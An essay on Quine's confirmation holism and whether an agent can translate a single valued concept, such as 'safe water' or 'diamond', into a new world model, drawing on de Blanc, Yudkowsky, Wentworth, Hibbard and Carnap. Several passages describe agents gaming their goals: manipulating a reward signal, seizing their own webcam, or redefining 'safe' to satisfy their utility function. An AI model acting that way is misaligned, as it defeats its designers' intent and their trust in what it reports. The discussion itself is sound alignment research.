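# Confirmation holism and translating a single valued concept between world models

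## Valued concepts, world models and predictions

Confirmation holism is the thesis that statements are tested against observation together, not one by one. The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave it its best-known form in the mid-twentieth century, as a claim about how evidence bears on scientific theories. The thesis also matters for a problem about goals. An agent, such as a person, an animal or a program, may want something that it describes in terms of its current model of the world, and may later adopt a better model in which that description fits nothing obvious. To keep wanting the same thing, the agent needs a translation, which is a rule for identifying what in the new model counts as the thing it valued in the old one. One method translates each valued concept separately, identifying it in the new model by the observations it leads the agent to expect. Quine's thesis threatens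 this method because it implies that a single concept does not lead the agent to expect any observations by itself.

### World models and utility functions

A world model is an agent's representation of what exists, how it changes and what the agent will observe. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a taxonomy of world models in machine learning, reserves the term for systems whose hidden state tracks how things outside the system change. This excludes systems whose hidden state only helps with a computation.

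Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used simple world models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the model takes the agent's action as input and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then outputs an observation, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The agent sees only the observations, so the hidden state is a latent, which is a variable in a world model that the agent does not observe directly.

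Most of what people think about is latent in this sense. John Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values refer to, that eyes register photons, and people infer trees, rocks and cars from them.

A utility function gives each state of the model a number that says how good the state is. An agent that does not know which state it will end up in can still use the function, by weighting each state's number by its probability. For an action *a*, the expected utility is

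$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s),$$

and the agent picks the action for which this sum is largest. In practice nobody writes out a number for every state. The numbers follow from a few concepts that matter, such as "safe water" or "my friend is happy", and these are the agent's valued concepts.

Valued concepts usually concern latent variables, including some that the agent will never be able to check. Wentworth gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. One can hope that this person lives a happy life, and that hope is about the person, even though no news of them will ever arrive.

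### A goal without an object

An agent's utility function can become unusable when the agent replaces its model of the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that uses a classical physics model and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function takes the movement of atoms as its input. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and which may not refer to them at all. Nothing in the new model can serve as input to the utility function. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goal.

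Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *ontology identification* describes an agent that fails to adapt its goal sensibly when its evidence about physics changes. The agent wants as much diamond as possible, and its programmers, who know atomic physics but no nuclear physics, have defined diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. When it receives evidence for nuclear physics, the simplest such hypothesis that fits is that a gigantic computer, itself built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer. The commonsense response would be to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing diamond. Yudkowsky calls this step utility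 rebinding and lists it as an open problem.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a version of the same article on a now inactive online encyclopedia, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that can block the step. The designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, or they may know this but not know where to find diamonds in the agent's model. A translation has to deal with the second problem even if physical theory never changes again.

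*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives some reason to think that translation problems don't often affect the things people care about. It notes that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, so human values survive changes to lower-level models. People still wanted safe water after learning about quarks, for example. But this reasoning doesn't cover changes to the high-level model itself, and Demski and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that they would like to have something to say about that case. Germ theory was such a change, since it gave people reason to distrust a clear, pleasant-tasting glass of water that they would once have called safe.

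### Translation as a map

In de Blanc's formulation, the agent's old utility function $U$ is defined only on $O_0$, the states of the old model. To evaluate $O_1$, the states of the new model, the agent therefore needs a function $\phi$ that maps each new state to an old one. It can then apply $U$ to the result, so its new utility function is the composition $U \circ \phi$.

A new state may have no exact counterpart, so de Blanc lets $\phi$ return probabilities over old states. The utility of a new state $t$ is then

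$$U_1(t) = \sum_{s \in O_0} \phi(s \mid t)\, U(s).$$

Suppose $\phi$ sends a new state to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7, and to an old state worth 0 with probability 0.3. The new state is then worth 0.7.

None of this determines which $\phi$ to use. Any map produces a well-defined utility function, even one that sends every new state to the best old state and so leaves the agent satisfied whatever happens. The agent therefore needs a standard for a good map. De Blanc's standard compares the two models as wholes, by how well each can imitate the other.

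The agent first needs a reason to translate the goal rather than drop it. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, also by Yudkowsky, describes someone who values warmth and then learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy. This person could conclude that warmth was an illusion and stop caring, or could start to care about disordered kinetic energy as they had cared about warmth. Both responses are internally consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either. Yudkowsky defends the second with an explicitly normative claim that, by default, people who learn that X consists of Y should feel about Y as they felt about X.

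The default leaves some cases open. Once the diamond agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 (chemically carbon, with two more neutrons than the common form) counts as carbon. Its old values don't determine the answer. Translating a concept can therefore involve a small decision about values, and a method that finds a single counterpart for the concept may make that decision implicitly.

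### Why prediction looks like a bridge

The old and new models may have no internal structure in common, but they share the same possible actions and observations. De Blanc treats these as fixed features of the agent's body, so every model it adopts must use the same ones. A thermometer can give the agent the same reading whether it believes in atoms or in quantum fields. Yudkowsky appeals to the old maxim of "saving the phenomena": a new theory must still reproduce the ordinary observations that people had already made, so heliocentric astronomy has to explain why the Sun appears to rise. If both models must account for the same observations, then observations are a natural place to look for a standard of good translation.

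An agent that switches world models keeps the same list of possible observations but may assign them different probabilities. Agents often switch because the new model predicts better somewhere. Even full agreement on the probabilities would leave much of the translation open. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who assign the same probability to everything they might observe but explain it with different latents. They trace to Quine the worry that models making the same testable predictions can differ radically in structure. Their theorems guarantee a translation only for latents that meet special conditions. Shared predictions therefore constrain translation, but it remains to be seen how tightly.

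Defining utility over observations from the start is one way to try to avoid translation. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designer wanted, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Yudkowsky's diamond case has a cruder version of the same flaw, since an agent told to obtain pictures of diamonds can take over its own webcam. An agent that uses observations to find the valued thing, but attaches utility to the thing itself, does not obviously have this problem.

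### Translating one concept at a time

The following sections examine a proposal for translating valued concepts one at a time. The first step is to work out a concept's predictive content, meaning the difference the concept makes to which observations the agent expects. The second is to search the new model for whatever makes the same difference there and give it the concept's place in the utility function. These steps are repeated for each valued concept, ignoring the rest of the old model.

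Translating only the valued concept avoids having to translate the rest of the model. De Blanc admits that his own method is not computationally tractable for large models, and most of what a large model contains has no bearing on what the agent wants. Wentworth gives a reason to hope that a search for a single concept's counterpart in another model could succeed, at least sometimes. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and you can probably learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien with a radically different world model could notice that pattern, because the pattern's predictive power does not depend on how anyone represents it. A search for a counterpart to "ghost", however, should presumably find nothing.

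Some theorists would go further and attach value to single propositions. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes that an agent evaluates events, such as the event that the water is safe, rather than complete physical worlds. In this view, quarks are no more fundamental than tables, because the agent infers both from experience. This would suit the proposal well, but a reviewer objects that the essay offers at most a hint of a solution to ontological crises, because it doesn't explain in what language the agent forms its propositions or how their values change with new observations.

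Hibbard (2012) made a related proposal earlier, in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He wanted agents that would not fool themselves by tampering with their own sensors, so he defined utility over the agent's learned model. The designer can't know in advance what that model will look like, so the utility function has to start as a specification, such as a text, an image, a recording or a table of numbers. Once the agent has learned a model, it matches the specification to some structure in it. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

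Hibbard tries the idea on a toy world with three hidden on-off variables. The agent's sensors report two of them, and it infers the third because the two reports run through a cycle of seven configurations, too many for two on-off variables to track. The specification amounts to "the variable that the sensors do not show", and exactly one variable in the learned model fits it. If there had been a fourth variable that the sensors did not show, two would have fitted, so what the specification picks out depends on what else the model contains. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match several things or nothing. He also assumes that a matching procedure exists. The concept-by-concept proposal can be read as an attempt to supply one that allows only predictions as specifications.

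The idea behind it is verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning lies in the observations that would count for or against it. If that is right, whatever corresponds to the same observations in the new model is the thing the agent valued, so a translation that matches those observations is correct.

The rest of the discussion uses the example of an agent that looks after a well and values safe water. In its old model, the only fact about the water is whether it is safe. The agent can't see this directly, so it dips a test strip, which it expects to turn blue if the water is safe. Later it learns some chemistry and microbiology. Its new model has concentrations of dissolved substances, counts of various organisms and an account of the reagent on the strip, but no variable labelled "safe". The agent wants to know which states in the new model are the ones it used to call safe. It does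 not value blue strips themselves, which it could produce with dye whether or not the water was safe.

Under the proposal, the agent starts from what "safe water" predicts, most obviously a blue strip. But the statement that the water is safe doesn't mention strips or colours, so it may not predict anything until the agent believes something about the strips.

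## Quine's argument that a single concept has no predictions of its own

Believing that the water is safe gives the agent at the well a reason to expect a blue strip only if it also believes that strips of this kind turn blue in safe water, that this strip still works, and that the light is good enough to see the colour. Quine thought that almost every statement about the world needs other beliefs in this way to predict anything, and he drew conclusions about what statements mean as well as how people test them.

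### From single words to the whole of science

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked two assumptions in the empiricism of his time. One is that analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("no bachelor is married"), differ sharply from synthetic statements, which are true because of how things are. The other is reductionism, the belief that each meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms that refer to immediate experience.

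Quine comes to reductionism through the verification theory of meaning, which also underlies the concept-by-concept proposal. The theory implies that two statements mean the same if and only if experience would confirm and disconfirm them in the same way. So he asks how exactly a statement is related to the experiences that count for or against it.

The oldest answer connects words to experience one at a time. Locke and Hume held that every idea either comes directly from the senses or is a compound of ideas that do. Applied to language, this means a word has meaning only if it names a sense datum (an item of immediate experience, such as a patch of blue) or abbreviates a compound of such names. "Safe" would have to be shorthand for some combination of colours, tastes and other sensations. Quine calls this demand intolerably restrictive. For instance, it's hard to see what sensation the word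 "of" could name.

Two developments made the statement, rather than the word, the unit of meaning. Empiricists began to emphasise verification, and people verify statements rather than words. Bertrand Russell showed how to define a phrase "in use", by rewriting the whole sentences that contain it without saying what the phrase itself stands for. "Safe" could then be acceptable to empiricists as long as every sentence containing it had an equivalent about sensations, even if the word alone had none.

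The logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap tried to carry out this reduction in a 1928 book, starting from a language for sense experience, logic and set theory. He treated points of space and time as sets of four numbers and gave rules for assigning sensory qualities to them to produce the "laziest" world that fits experience. Quine objected that these rules never translate "quality *q* is at point *x*, *y*, *z*, *t*" into the starting language. The rules determine which of these statements to accept by maximising and minimising features of the whole assignment, which is revised as more experience comes in. Whether to accept any one statement depends on how well the whole assignment meets these criteria, so no list of sensations belongs to that statement alone.

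A weaker form of reductionism persisted after Carnap's attempt. It holds that each synthetic statement has its own range of possible sensory events that would make it more likely, and another that would make it less likely. This is close to what the translation proposal needs, since a concept's predictive content also depends on which observations go with it. Quine answers that our statements about the external world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He considers even a single statement too small a unit, and concludes that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science".

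The essay contains surprisingly little direct argument for that conclusion. Carnap's failure shows that one ambitious reduction didn't work for one kind of statement. Quine's claim that no statement has confirming experiences of its own goes further, and he himself calls it a countersuggestion. He also admits that the problem of giving any explicit theory of how experience confirms a statement baffles him.

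Quine does allow that some statements seem closer to experience than others. "There are brick houses on Elm Street" seems to go with particular experiences in a way that a law of logic doesn't. Quine explains this as a loose association, which reflects how likely people are in practice to revise that statement rather than another when experience surprises them. "The water in this well is safe" presumably lies somewhere between statements about brick houses and statements about atoms. A statement about a valued concept can therefore have a special connection with some observations, but for Quine the connection comes from people's habits of revision, not from content the statement has by itself.

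Quine has a similar account of physical objects. They are posits, which people assume because they make it easier to get from one statement about experience to another, much as irrational numbers simplify the algebra of rational ones. Nobody can define them in terms of experience, and their role in the whole system is the justification for assuming them. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a definition of "safe water" in terms of observations.

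### Uranus and Mercury

A better reason to believe in some kind of holism comes from how scientists deal with failed predictions. Verhaegh describes the standard pair of cases in *Quine’s ‘Needlessly Strong’ Holism*. When astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory led them to expect, they kept his law of gravitation and gave up their belief about the number of planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Mercury's perihelion (the point in its orbit closest to the Sun) also shifted in a way that the calculations did not explain, but in that case physicists eventually gave up Newton's law. The shift is an effect of relativity, which is strong for Mercury because it is so close to the Sun.

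The two failures look alike. In both, astronomers calculated a planet's orbit from Newton's law and many other beliefs, and the planet was not where they predicted. The other beliefs concerned the number of planets, the quality of the telescopes, the methods for measuring angles, distances and times, the skill of the observers and the exactness of the mathematics. Astronomers could not tell from the mismatch alone which belief to give up. An astronomer who remembered Uranus could reasonably have looked for another unseen planet near Mercury.

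The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made the general point before Quine. Morrison, in *Evidential Holism*, quotes him as saying that a scientist who derives a prediction from a proposition also uses a group of theories that he accepts as beyond dispute. Such a group is much smaller than the whole of science, and most readers think Duhem was talking only about physics, though Verhaegh doubts this. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, denies that Duhem's thesis is the "Duhem-Quine thesis".

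Two claims often go under that name, and Verhaegh separates them:

- The prediction thesis: a single hypothesis does not imply any observation categorical. Only clusters of theoretical sentences do.
- The falsification thesis: when a predicted observation categorical turns out to be false, logic does not determine which sentence in the cluster is false.

An observation categorical is a general expectation that links one observation to another, such as Quine's "when the sun rises, the birds sing". For the well, one might be "whenever a strip goes into this water, it turns blue".

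The falsification thesis follows from the prediction thesis by elementary logic. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the water is safe, *O* the prediction that the strip turns blue, and *A* the auxiliary assumptions, meaning the further beliefs that the agent needs to get from *H* to *O*. Then

$$\text{from } (H \land A) \to O \ \text{ and } \ \neg O, \ \text{ infer } \ \neg(H \land A),$$

and $\neg(H \land A)$ is just $\neg H \lor \neg A$. If the strip stays white, the agent can conclude that the water is unsafe or that something is wrong with its beliefs about the strip, the light and so on. Deduction takes it no further.

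Quine defends the prediction thesis on empirical grounds. Scientific practice supports it, as the two planets illustrate. He also thinks that nobody could learn the language of science by deriving it step by step from observation sentences, so nobody can reverse the derivation to reduce the theory to observations. Robert Nozick asked him whether people could have a language without this kind of holism. According to Verhaegh, Quine replied that observation sentences already make up a rudimentary language without it, but that he saw no hope of a science as powerful as ours without holism.

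The prediction thesis has a trivial exception. If you join all the sentences in a cluster with "and", the resulting sentence implies the prediction on its own. You can do the same to a concept. If "safe\*" means that the water is safe, the strip works and the light is good, then finding that the water is safe\* would let the agent expect a blue strip without any further belief about strips or light. But building these auxiliary assumptions into the concept changes what the agent values, because it wants the villagers to have safe water even if every strip in the box has stopped working.

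Even strong opponents of holism tend to accept the prediction thesis. The falsification thesis has more critics. Elliott Sober, for example, objects that scientists usually have independent reasons to trust their auxiliary assumptions. Verhaegh replies that the thesis concerns only what can be settled by logic. Scientists can still rely on what Duhem called good sense, and on Quine's own maxims of keeping theories simple and changing as little as possible.

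The argument so far treats prediction as deduction, which is unrealistic for an agent with a probabilistic world model. Morrison points out that on a Bayesian account hypotheses make observations more or less probable without implying them, so the short deduction above no longer works. The prediction thesis still seems right in a probabilistic form. "The water is safe" does not determine the probability of a blue strip unless the agent also has some belief about how often strips fail.

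The probabilistic view also makes the consequences of holism milder. Morrison stresses that even if an experiment tests a cluster jointly, scientists can still use further considerations to divide the credit or blame among its members. Even Quine agreed, and was happy for scientists to use probability and statistics to assess individual statements against their existing beliefs.

### How large a cluster?

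The prediction thesis leaves open whether a cluster has four sentences in it or four million. In "Two Dogmas" Quine seems to say that it always contains everything. Verhaegh finds three separate claims there about the scope of holism:

- Maximal inclusion: only the whole of science implies any prediction, so a failed prediction falsifies the whole of science.
- Universal revisability: no statement is immune to revision, because every statement helps to imply at least one prediction.
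- Maximal integration: the sciences form a single system, so holism applies to all of them together and not just to each one separately.

Maximal inclusion entails universal revisability, but not the other way round. Suppose a belief about dyes helps the well agent to predict the colours of strips and nothing else. An unexpected colour can give the agent reason to revise that belief, but the belief plays no part in its predictions about rainfall. Maximal integration is a further commitment, because someone who thinks the social sciences have their own aims and methods could accept maximal inclusion within the social sciences and within the natural sciences while denying that the two form one system.

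Forty years later Quine wrote that he regretted his "needlessly strong" statement of holism. He now spoke of clusters with "critical semantic mass", which are just large enough to imply an observable effect. In other late writings he said that modest chunks of theory were enough. Most commentators have read this as a retreat from an extreme view to a moderate one, and Morrison also describes it as a retreat.

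Verhaegh argues that Quine changed only his emphasis. His main evidence is what Quine writes in the supposed retractions just after expressing regret, which is that the claim about the whole of science is "true enough in a legalistic sort of way" but distracts from how statements vary in their distance from observation. Elsewhere Quine calls the claim an "uninteresting legalism" and says that little is gained by insisting on it, but he never calls it false.

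In Verhaegh's explanation of the legalism, a small cluster of sentences implies the prediction, given a fixed language and logic. If the prediction fails, however, you could keep every sentence in the cluster and revise the logic or the rules of the language, which all clusters share. In that sense everything is involved. But Quine never needed this for his attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction. It was enough that each prediction relies on several sentences, so that a failed prediction can always be blamed on something else, and that every sentence is open to revision.

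A parallel dispute concerns logic. The later Quine seems to exempt logical truths from revision because deleting one from a set of premises is pointless when the remaining premises still imply it. Verhaegh answers that one can still revise the underlying logic from which the truth follows. He also draws on Quine's remark that, in translating an unknown language, it counts overwhelmingly against a translation manual if it has the speakers casually accepting contradictions. For Quine, this is a sensible policy of preserving what is obvious. The policy applies to obvious facts as much as to logic and makes neither immune to revision.

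Verhaegh's reading fits the texts better. It also fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, which describes Quine's outright changes of mind as rare and the theory as a whole as relevant in principle, though perhaps never in practice. Still, "true in a legalistic way" is a weak kind of truth, and you could defend the usual reading by pointing out that Quine stopped asserting the claim that made the essay famous. The dispute makes little difference to an agent working out what "safe water" predicts in its old model. The agent uses one language and one logic throughout, so the cluster can be small on either reading. The legalistic possibility matters only when the agent moves to a new model and has to decide what its old words will mean there.

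The compactness of first-order logic is another reason to doubt maximal inclusion. Compactness means that anything that follows from a set of premises follows from some finite subset of them, so a deduction never needs all of an infinite theory. (Morrison loosely describes every finite subset as implying it, which is too strong.) Morrison reports that Alan Weir takes compactness to refute the prediction thesis itself, if predicting just means deducing. That seems too quick, because the finite subset may still contain a thousand sentences, and compactness doesn't guarantee that one sentence is ever enough.

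### The objection to translating one concept at a time

With these distinctions in place, the objection to the translation proposal looks like this:

1. The content of a concept is the difference it makes to which observations the agent expects.
2. Only clusters of sentences imply observations.
3. A concept makes a difference to what the agent expects only through sentences that contain it.
4. So no concept has content by itself.

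Premise 1 is the proposal's starting point, so its defenders can hardly reject it. Premise 2 is the prediction thesis. Premise 3 extends the argument from sentences to concepts, and it seems fairly secure. The word "safe" is neither true nor false and rules nothing out, whereas the sentence "the water in this well is safe" can rule something out once the agent has suitable beliefs about strips. Quine mentions in a footnote that C. I. Lewis stated a version of the verification theory for terms, on which a term's meaning is a criterion in the mind for applying or refusing to apply it. But to apply "safe" to the water is to judge that the water is safe, so Lewis's version doesn't get around premise 3.

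The conclusion is slightly too general, because Quine exempted observation sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly presents holism as a claim about most sentences, one that Carnap had also accepted. A word like "blue" may well have content by itself. This doesn't help the agent much, because it doesn't value blue strips, and most of what people value is as far from direct observation as safe water is.

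More importantly, the conclusion is only that "safe water" has no content without some further beliefs, not that its content depends on all of the agent's other beliefs and concepts. Premises 1 to 3 do not imply content holism, the thesis that the content of each concept depends on the content of all the others, just as "everybody has a parent" doesn't imply that everybody is everybody's child.

In the well example, four beliefs together imply that the agent will see blue: the water is safe, strips turn blue in safe water, this strip works, and the light is good. The implication needs all four and is unaffected by adding unrelated beliefs, such as beliefs about the tides. So "safe water" predicts nothing alone, and for this prediction it depends on exactly three other beliefs. Reaching content holism by this route would require replacing premise 2 with maximal inclusion, a claim Quine later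 regarded as a legalism.

Another argument for content holism relies on chains of dependence. The agent's beliefs about strips have content only given beliefs about reagents, which have content only given some chemistry, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of a chain of inferences from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". If dependence passes along every link, and chains connect every concept to every other, then each concept depends on all the others, however small the individual clusters are.

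But this kind of dependence isn't obviously transitive when it concerns predictions. Suppose the manufacturer sells a control solution for checking whether a strip works. To predict from "this strip works" how the strip will react to the solution, the agent needs beliefs about what the solution contains. It doesn't need those beliefs to predict that a working strip will turn blue in safe water. A holist could reply that the agent has to understand "this strip works" before it can use it, and that understanding it includes knowing about the control solution. That may be true, but it is a further claim about understanding. Under premise 1, content is measured by expected observations, and the agent expects the same blue strip whatever it thinks the solution contains.

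### From evidence to content

The argument for content holism combines a claim about evidence with a claim about meaning. Block (1998), in *Holism*, states that if statements can be tested against evidence only together, and the meaning of a statement is its method of confirmation, then statements have meaning only together. Morrison argues more carefully that the prediction thesis and verificationism lead to holism only if every prediction needs the whole of science. If smaller clusters suffice, they lead to molecularism, the view that the meaning of a word or sentence depends on a limited number of others. "Kill" may depend on "cause" and "die" but not on "koala". Atomism is the view that the meaning of a word or sentence depends on no others.

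Quine retained the notion of empirical content. According to *Quine, evidence, and our science*, he later identified a theory's empirical content with the totality of its observation categoricals. This definition doesn't determine how much of that content belongs to any particular concept.

Philosophers who dislike meaning holism often accept the claim about evidence but resist the claim about meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore wrote the best-known attack on meaning holism, *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). They thought most of the doctrines associated with Duhem and Quine were probably right about evidence, but that Quine's inference from evidence to meaning was fallacious. One of their charges is that the argument equivocates on the word "statement". Harrell examines this charge at length in *Confirmation holism and semantic holism*.

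The worry is that "statement" may mean a claim in Quine's premise about evidence and a string of words in his premise about meaning, in which case the premises are about different things and his conclusion doesn't follow. Evidence supports or undermines claims, which already have their content, whereas a theory of meaning has to explain how a string of words gets its content, since the same string could have meant something else. Harrell offers a shorter version of Quine's argument that he thinks avoids the charge, and Samir Okasha has also defended Quine's inference against Fodor and Lepore. Ávila, in *The Crusade of Fodor and Lepore against Quine’s Holism*, objects that they misunderstand how Quine connects evidence with meaning, and that their attack assumes a kind of atomism without saying so.

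The charge of equivocation seems less serious for an agent with an explicit world model. "Safe" is a variable in that model, and the model specifies how the probabilities of observations depend on the variable's value. The agent can ask how evidence bears on this variable and what the same variable corresponds to in a new model.

You can block the argument by rejecting verificationism, which has few defenders today. But this is hard to do while keeping the translation proposal, which relies on verificationism to justify trusting a match in observations.

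#### When beliefs change but content doesn't

Content holism also needs the assumption that the relation between a word's meaning and the facts that determine it is one-to-one, so that no two sets of determining facts give the word the same meaning. These facts include the beliefs people express with the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that without this assumption, a change in one such fact could affect the determining facts for every other word without changing all the meanings.

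Predictive content, by contrast, can stay the same when auxiliary beliefs differ. In a made-up example, one agent believes that the light at the well is always good but that one strip in ten is dead, and dead strips stay white. A second agent believes that every strip works but that on one visit in ten the light is so poor that a blue strip looks white. Both think that a working strip stays white in unsafe water. Each therefore expects to see blue with probability 0.9 if the water is safe and 0 if it isn't, so "safe" makes the same difference to what they expect to see.

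The match holds only for the observations in the example. If both agents also have a light meter, then on a day with good light the second agent becomes certain that safe water will show blue, while the first still gives this a probability of 0.9. So how much an agent can change its other beliefs without affecting the content of "safe" depends on which observations you count. This conclusion is much weaker than the holist's claim that every change of belief alters every meaning, which implies that the content of the agent's value would change each time it learned anything.

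#### Atomists and molecularists

Atomists avoid the problem by denying that a concept's content comes from its relations to other beliefs. Their theories are usually causal. On one kind, associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a word refers to whatever kind of thing was present when people first introduced it. On another, developed by Fred Dretske, Fodor and others, a word refers to whatever reliably causes people to apply it.

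Both kinds of causal account have trouble with the well example. The first sample that the agent called "safe" was also cold, clear and local, so the sample alone can't settle which of these properties the word refers to. Beliefs about kinds are the obvious candidate for settling it. If "safe" instead refers to whatever makes the agent apply the word, then it refers to water that is safe or dyed, because dyed water also turns strips blue. The agent could then never be wrong about dyed water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no causal account has convincingly kept errors like this out of what a word refers to. Even a successful account would replace the translation proposal rather than rescue it, because the agent would be looking for what its word refers to and not for matching observations.

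Molecularism suits the proposal better because it lets the content of "safe water" depend on beliefs about strips and illness but not on beliefs about the price of strips. The usual objection is that nobody can say in a principled way which beliefs count. If the beliefs that count are those true because of meaning, the molecularist needs the analytic-synthetic distinction that Quine attacked. Some philosophers have concluded that if any of a word's inferential connections are part of its meaning, then all of them are.

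Block calls this argument fallacious, because there is also no principled line between bald men and others, and it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. But he thinks the argument points to a real problem. If only analytic truths can constitute meaning, and there are no analytic truths, then nothing constitutes meaning, which is as bad for holists as it is for molecularists. Someone who works with predictive content can draw the line differently, by asking which beliefs a given prediction requires. The prediction of a blue strip requires the belief "This strip works", which is about the strip and is not a truth about the meaning of "safe".

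Holism can also be defended without verificationism. Block observes that students of Newtonian physics don't learn "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" from definitions in terms they already understand, because no such definitions exist. They learn the words together, along with ways of solving problems. David Lewis proposed to define scientific terms all at once, by the roles they play in a whole theory. If an agent's valued concepts belong to a group like this, it may have to translate several of them together, though a group of four terms is far smaller than the whole language.

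### Keeping a sentence by changing its meaning

Quine's claim that any statement can be held true "come what may" drew a well-known objection. Grünbaum, in *The Duhemian Argument*, argued that no general feature of logic guarantees this. Suppose a physicist deduces *O* from a hypothesis *H* and auxiliary assumptions *A*, and then observes that *O* is false. To keep *H* and account for the observation, the physicist needs some revised auxiliary assumptions *A′* such that

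$$(H \land A') \to \neg O.$$

Letting *A′* be $\neg O$ would satisfy the formula but explain nothing. Whether there is a serious candidate for *A′* depends on the subject matter. Morrison calls the mistake a non sequitur, because the fact that any member of a cluster might be responsible for a failed prediction doesn't imply that each member could be kept by changing something else. Many commentators have since argued that Quine made this inference and Duhem did not.

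In a later paper, which Verhaegh discusses, Grünbaum turned the objection into a dilemma. People drink buttermilk and feel fine, but you could still keep the sentence "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" by letting "ordinary buttermilk" mean what "arsenic" means now. So the falsification thesis is false if meanings have to stay fixed, because sometimes no revision elsewhere will save the hypothesis, and true but trivial if meanings may change. Fodor and Lepore made the same complaint about "burning is the liberation of phlogiston", which anyone can go on asserting if it now means that some cat has whiskers.

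Quine replied in a 1962 letter, accepting that the thesis was trivial. He wrote that he found Grünbaum's case persuasive and had never put the thesis forward as interesting in itself. He didn't mind even the extreme case of "sustaining a law by changing a meaning", since the division between meaning and fact was part of what he was questioning. Verhaegh adds that this doesn't make such manoeuvres common, because the maxim of changing as little as possible counts against them.

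Unlike a scientist redefining "buttermilk", an agent could gain a great deal by redefining "safe". Suppose the strips stay white and the villagers fall ill. The agent could still call the water safe by letting "safe" apply to whatever is in the well. If its utility function refers to safe water, this would satisfy it perfectly, as would a map that sends every new state to the best old one. An agent that wants to keep its values has to distinguish translating a concept from redefining it, but Quine's letter provides no sharp line between change of meaning and change of belief.

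David Chalmers has argued that there must be a criterion for when meaning has changed, because the norms for revising beliefs have obvious exceptions that only a change of meaning can explain. Topey (2018), in *Quinean holism, analyticity, and diachronic rational norms*, replies that choices about how to use language can themselves be rationally assessed, so there are no exceptions to explain. If Topey is right, the agent could criticise the new use of "safe" without first deciding whether the word's meaning has changed. However, the norm he proposes is one of coherence, which a self-serving redefinition can satisfy.

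Predictions give the agent a more concrete check. If it keeps its beliefs about the strips unchanged and counts whatever is in the well as "safe", then "the water is safe" no longer gives it any reason to expect blue.

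## Stating what one concept predicts, given a theory

To run that check, the agent needs a record of what "safe water" led it to expect, along with the beliefs about strips behind each expectation. A definition Rudolf Carnap published in 1956 supplies such a record for predictions that follow deductively. Using probability instead of deduction suits the agent better, but the agent must then either average over its uncertainty about the strips or keep a separate prediction for each state the strips might be in.

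### Carnap's criterion of significance

Carnap wanted to separate theoretical terms that belong in science, such as "electron", from terms that don't. A. J. Ayer had already tried something similar for statements. He counted a statement as meaningful if, together with other premises, it implies some observation that those premises don't imply alone. Kaplan recalls Isaiah Berlin's objection to this in *Significance and Analyticity*. Applied to the well, the objection is that "the water is blessed" and the added premise "if the water is blessed, the strip will turn blue" together imply a blue strip. The added premise doesn't imply this alone, so the statement about blessing passes. Almost any statement passes, because Ayer put no restriction on the added premises.

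Carnap therefore fixed the theory in advance. Lutz (2014), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, reproduces the definition from Carnap's paper *The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts*. It needs some notation:

- $L_O$ is the observation language, whose non-logical terms stand for observable things and properties.
- $L_T$ is the theoretical language, and $V_T$ is the set of its non-logical terms.
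- $T$ is the conjunction of the theory's postulates, which use only terms from $V_T$.
- $C$ is the conjunction of the correspondence rules, which connect theoretical terms with observation terms.
- $K$ is a set of theoretical terms that have already passed the test.

A term $M$ that belongs to $V_T$ but not to $K$ is significant relative to $K$ if there are sentences $S_M$ and $S_K$ in $L_T$ and $S_O$ in $L_O$ such that

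(a) $M$ is the only non-logical term in $S_M$;

(b) every non-logical term in $S_K$ belongs to $K$;

(c) $S_M \land S_K \land T \land C$ is consistent;

(d) $S_M \land S_K \land T \land C \models S_O$;

(e) $S_K \land T \land C \not\models S_O$.

The symbol $\models$ means "implies". Clauses (d) and (e) together say that the sentence about $M$ adds an observable consequence. Clause (c) is needed because a contradiction implies everything, and clause (a) ensures that the consequence isn't due to another term in the same sentence. Berlin's trick fails because $S_K$ may contain only terms that have already passed, which excludes "if the water is blessed, the strip will turn blue" as an extra premise.

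The second part of the definition removes the reference to $K$. A term is significant, given the theory, if it comes last in some finite sequence of terms in which each is significant relative to those before it. The first term must be significant with $K$ empty, so that $S_K$ is a logical truth.

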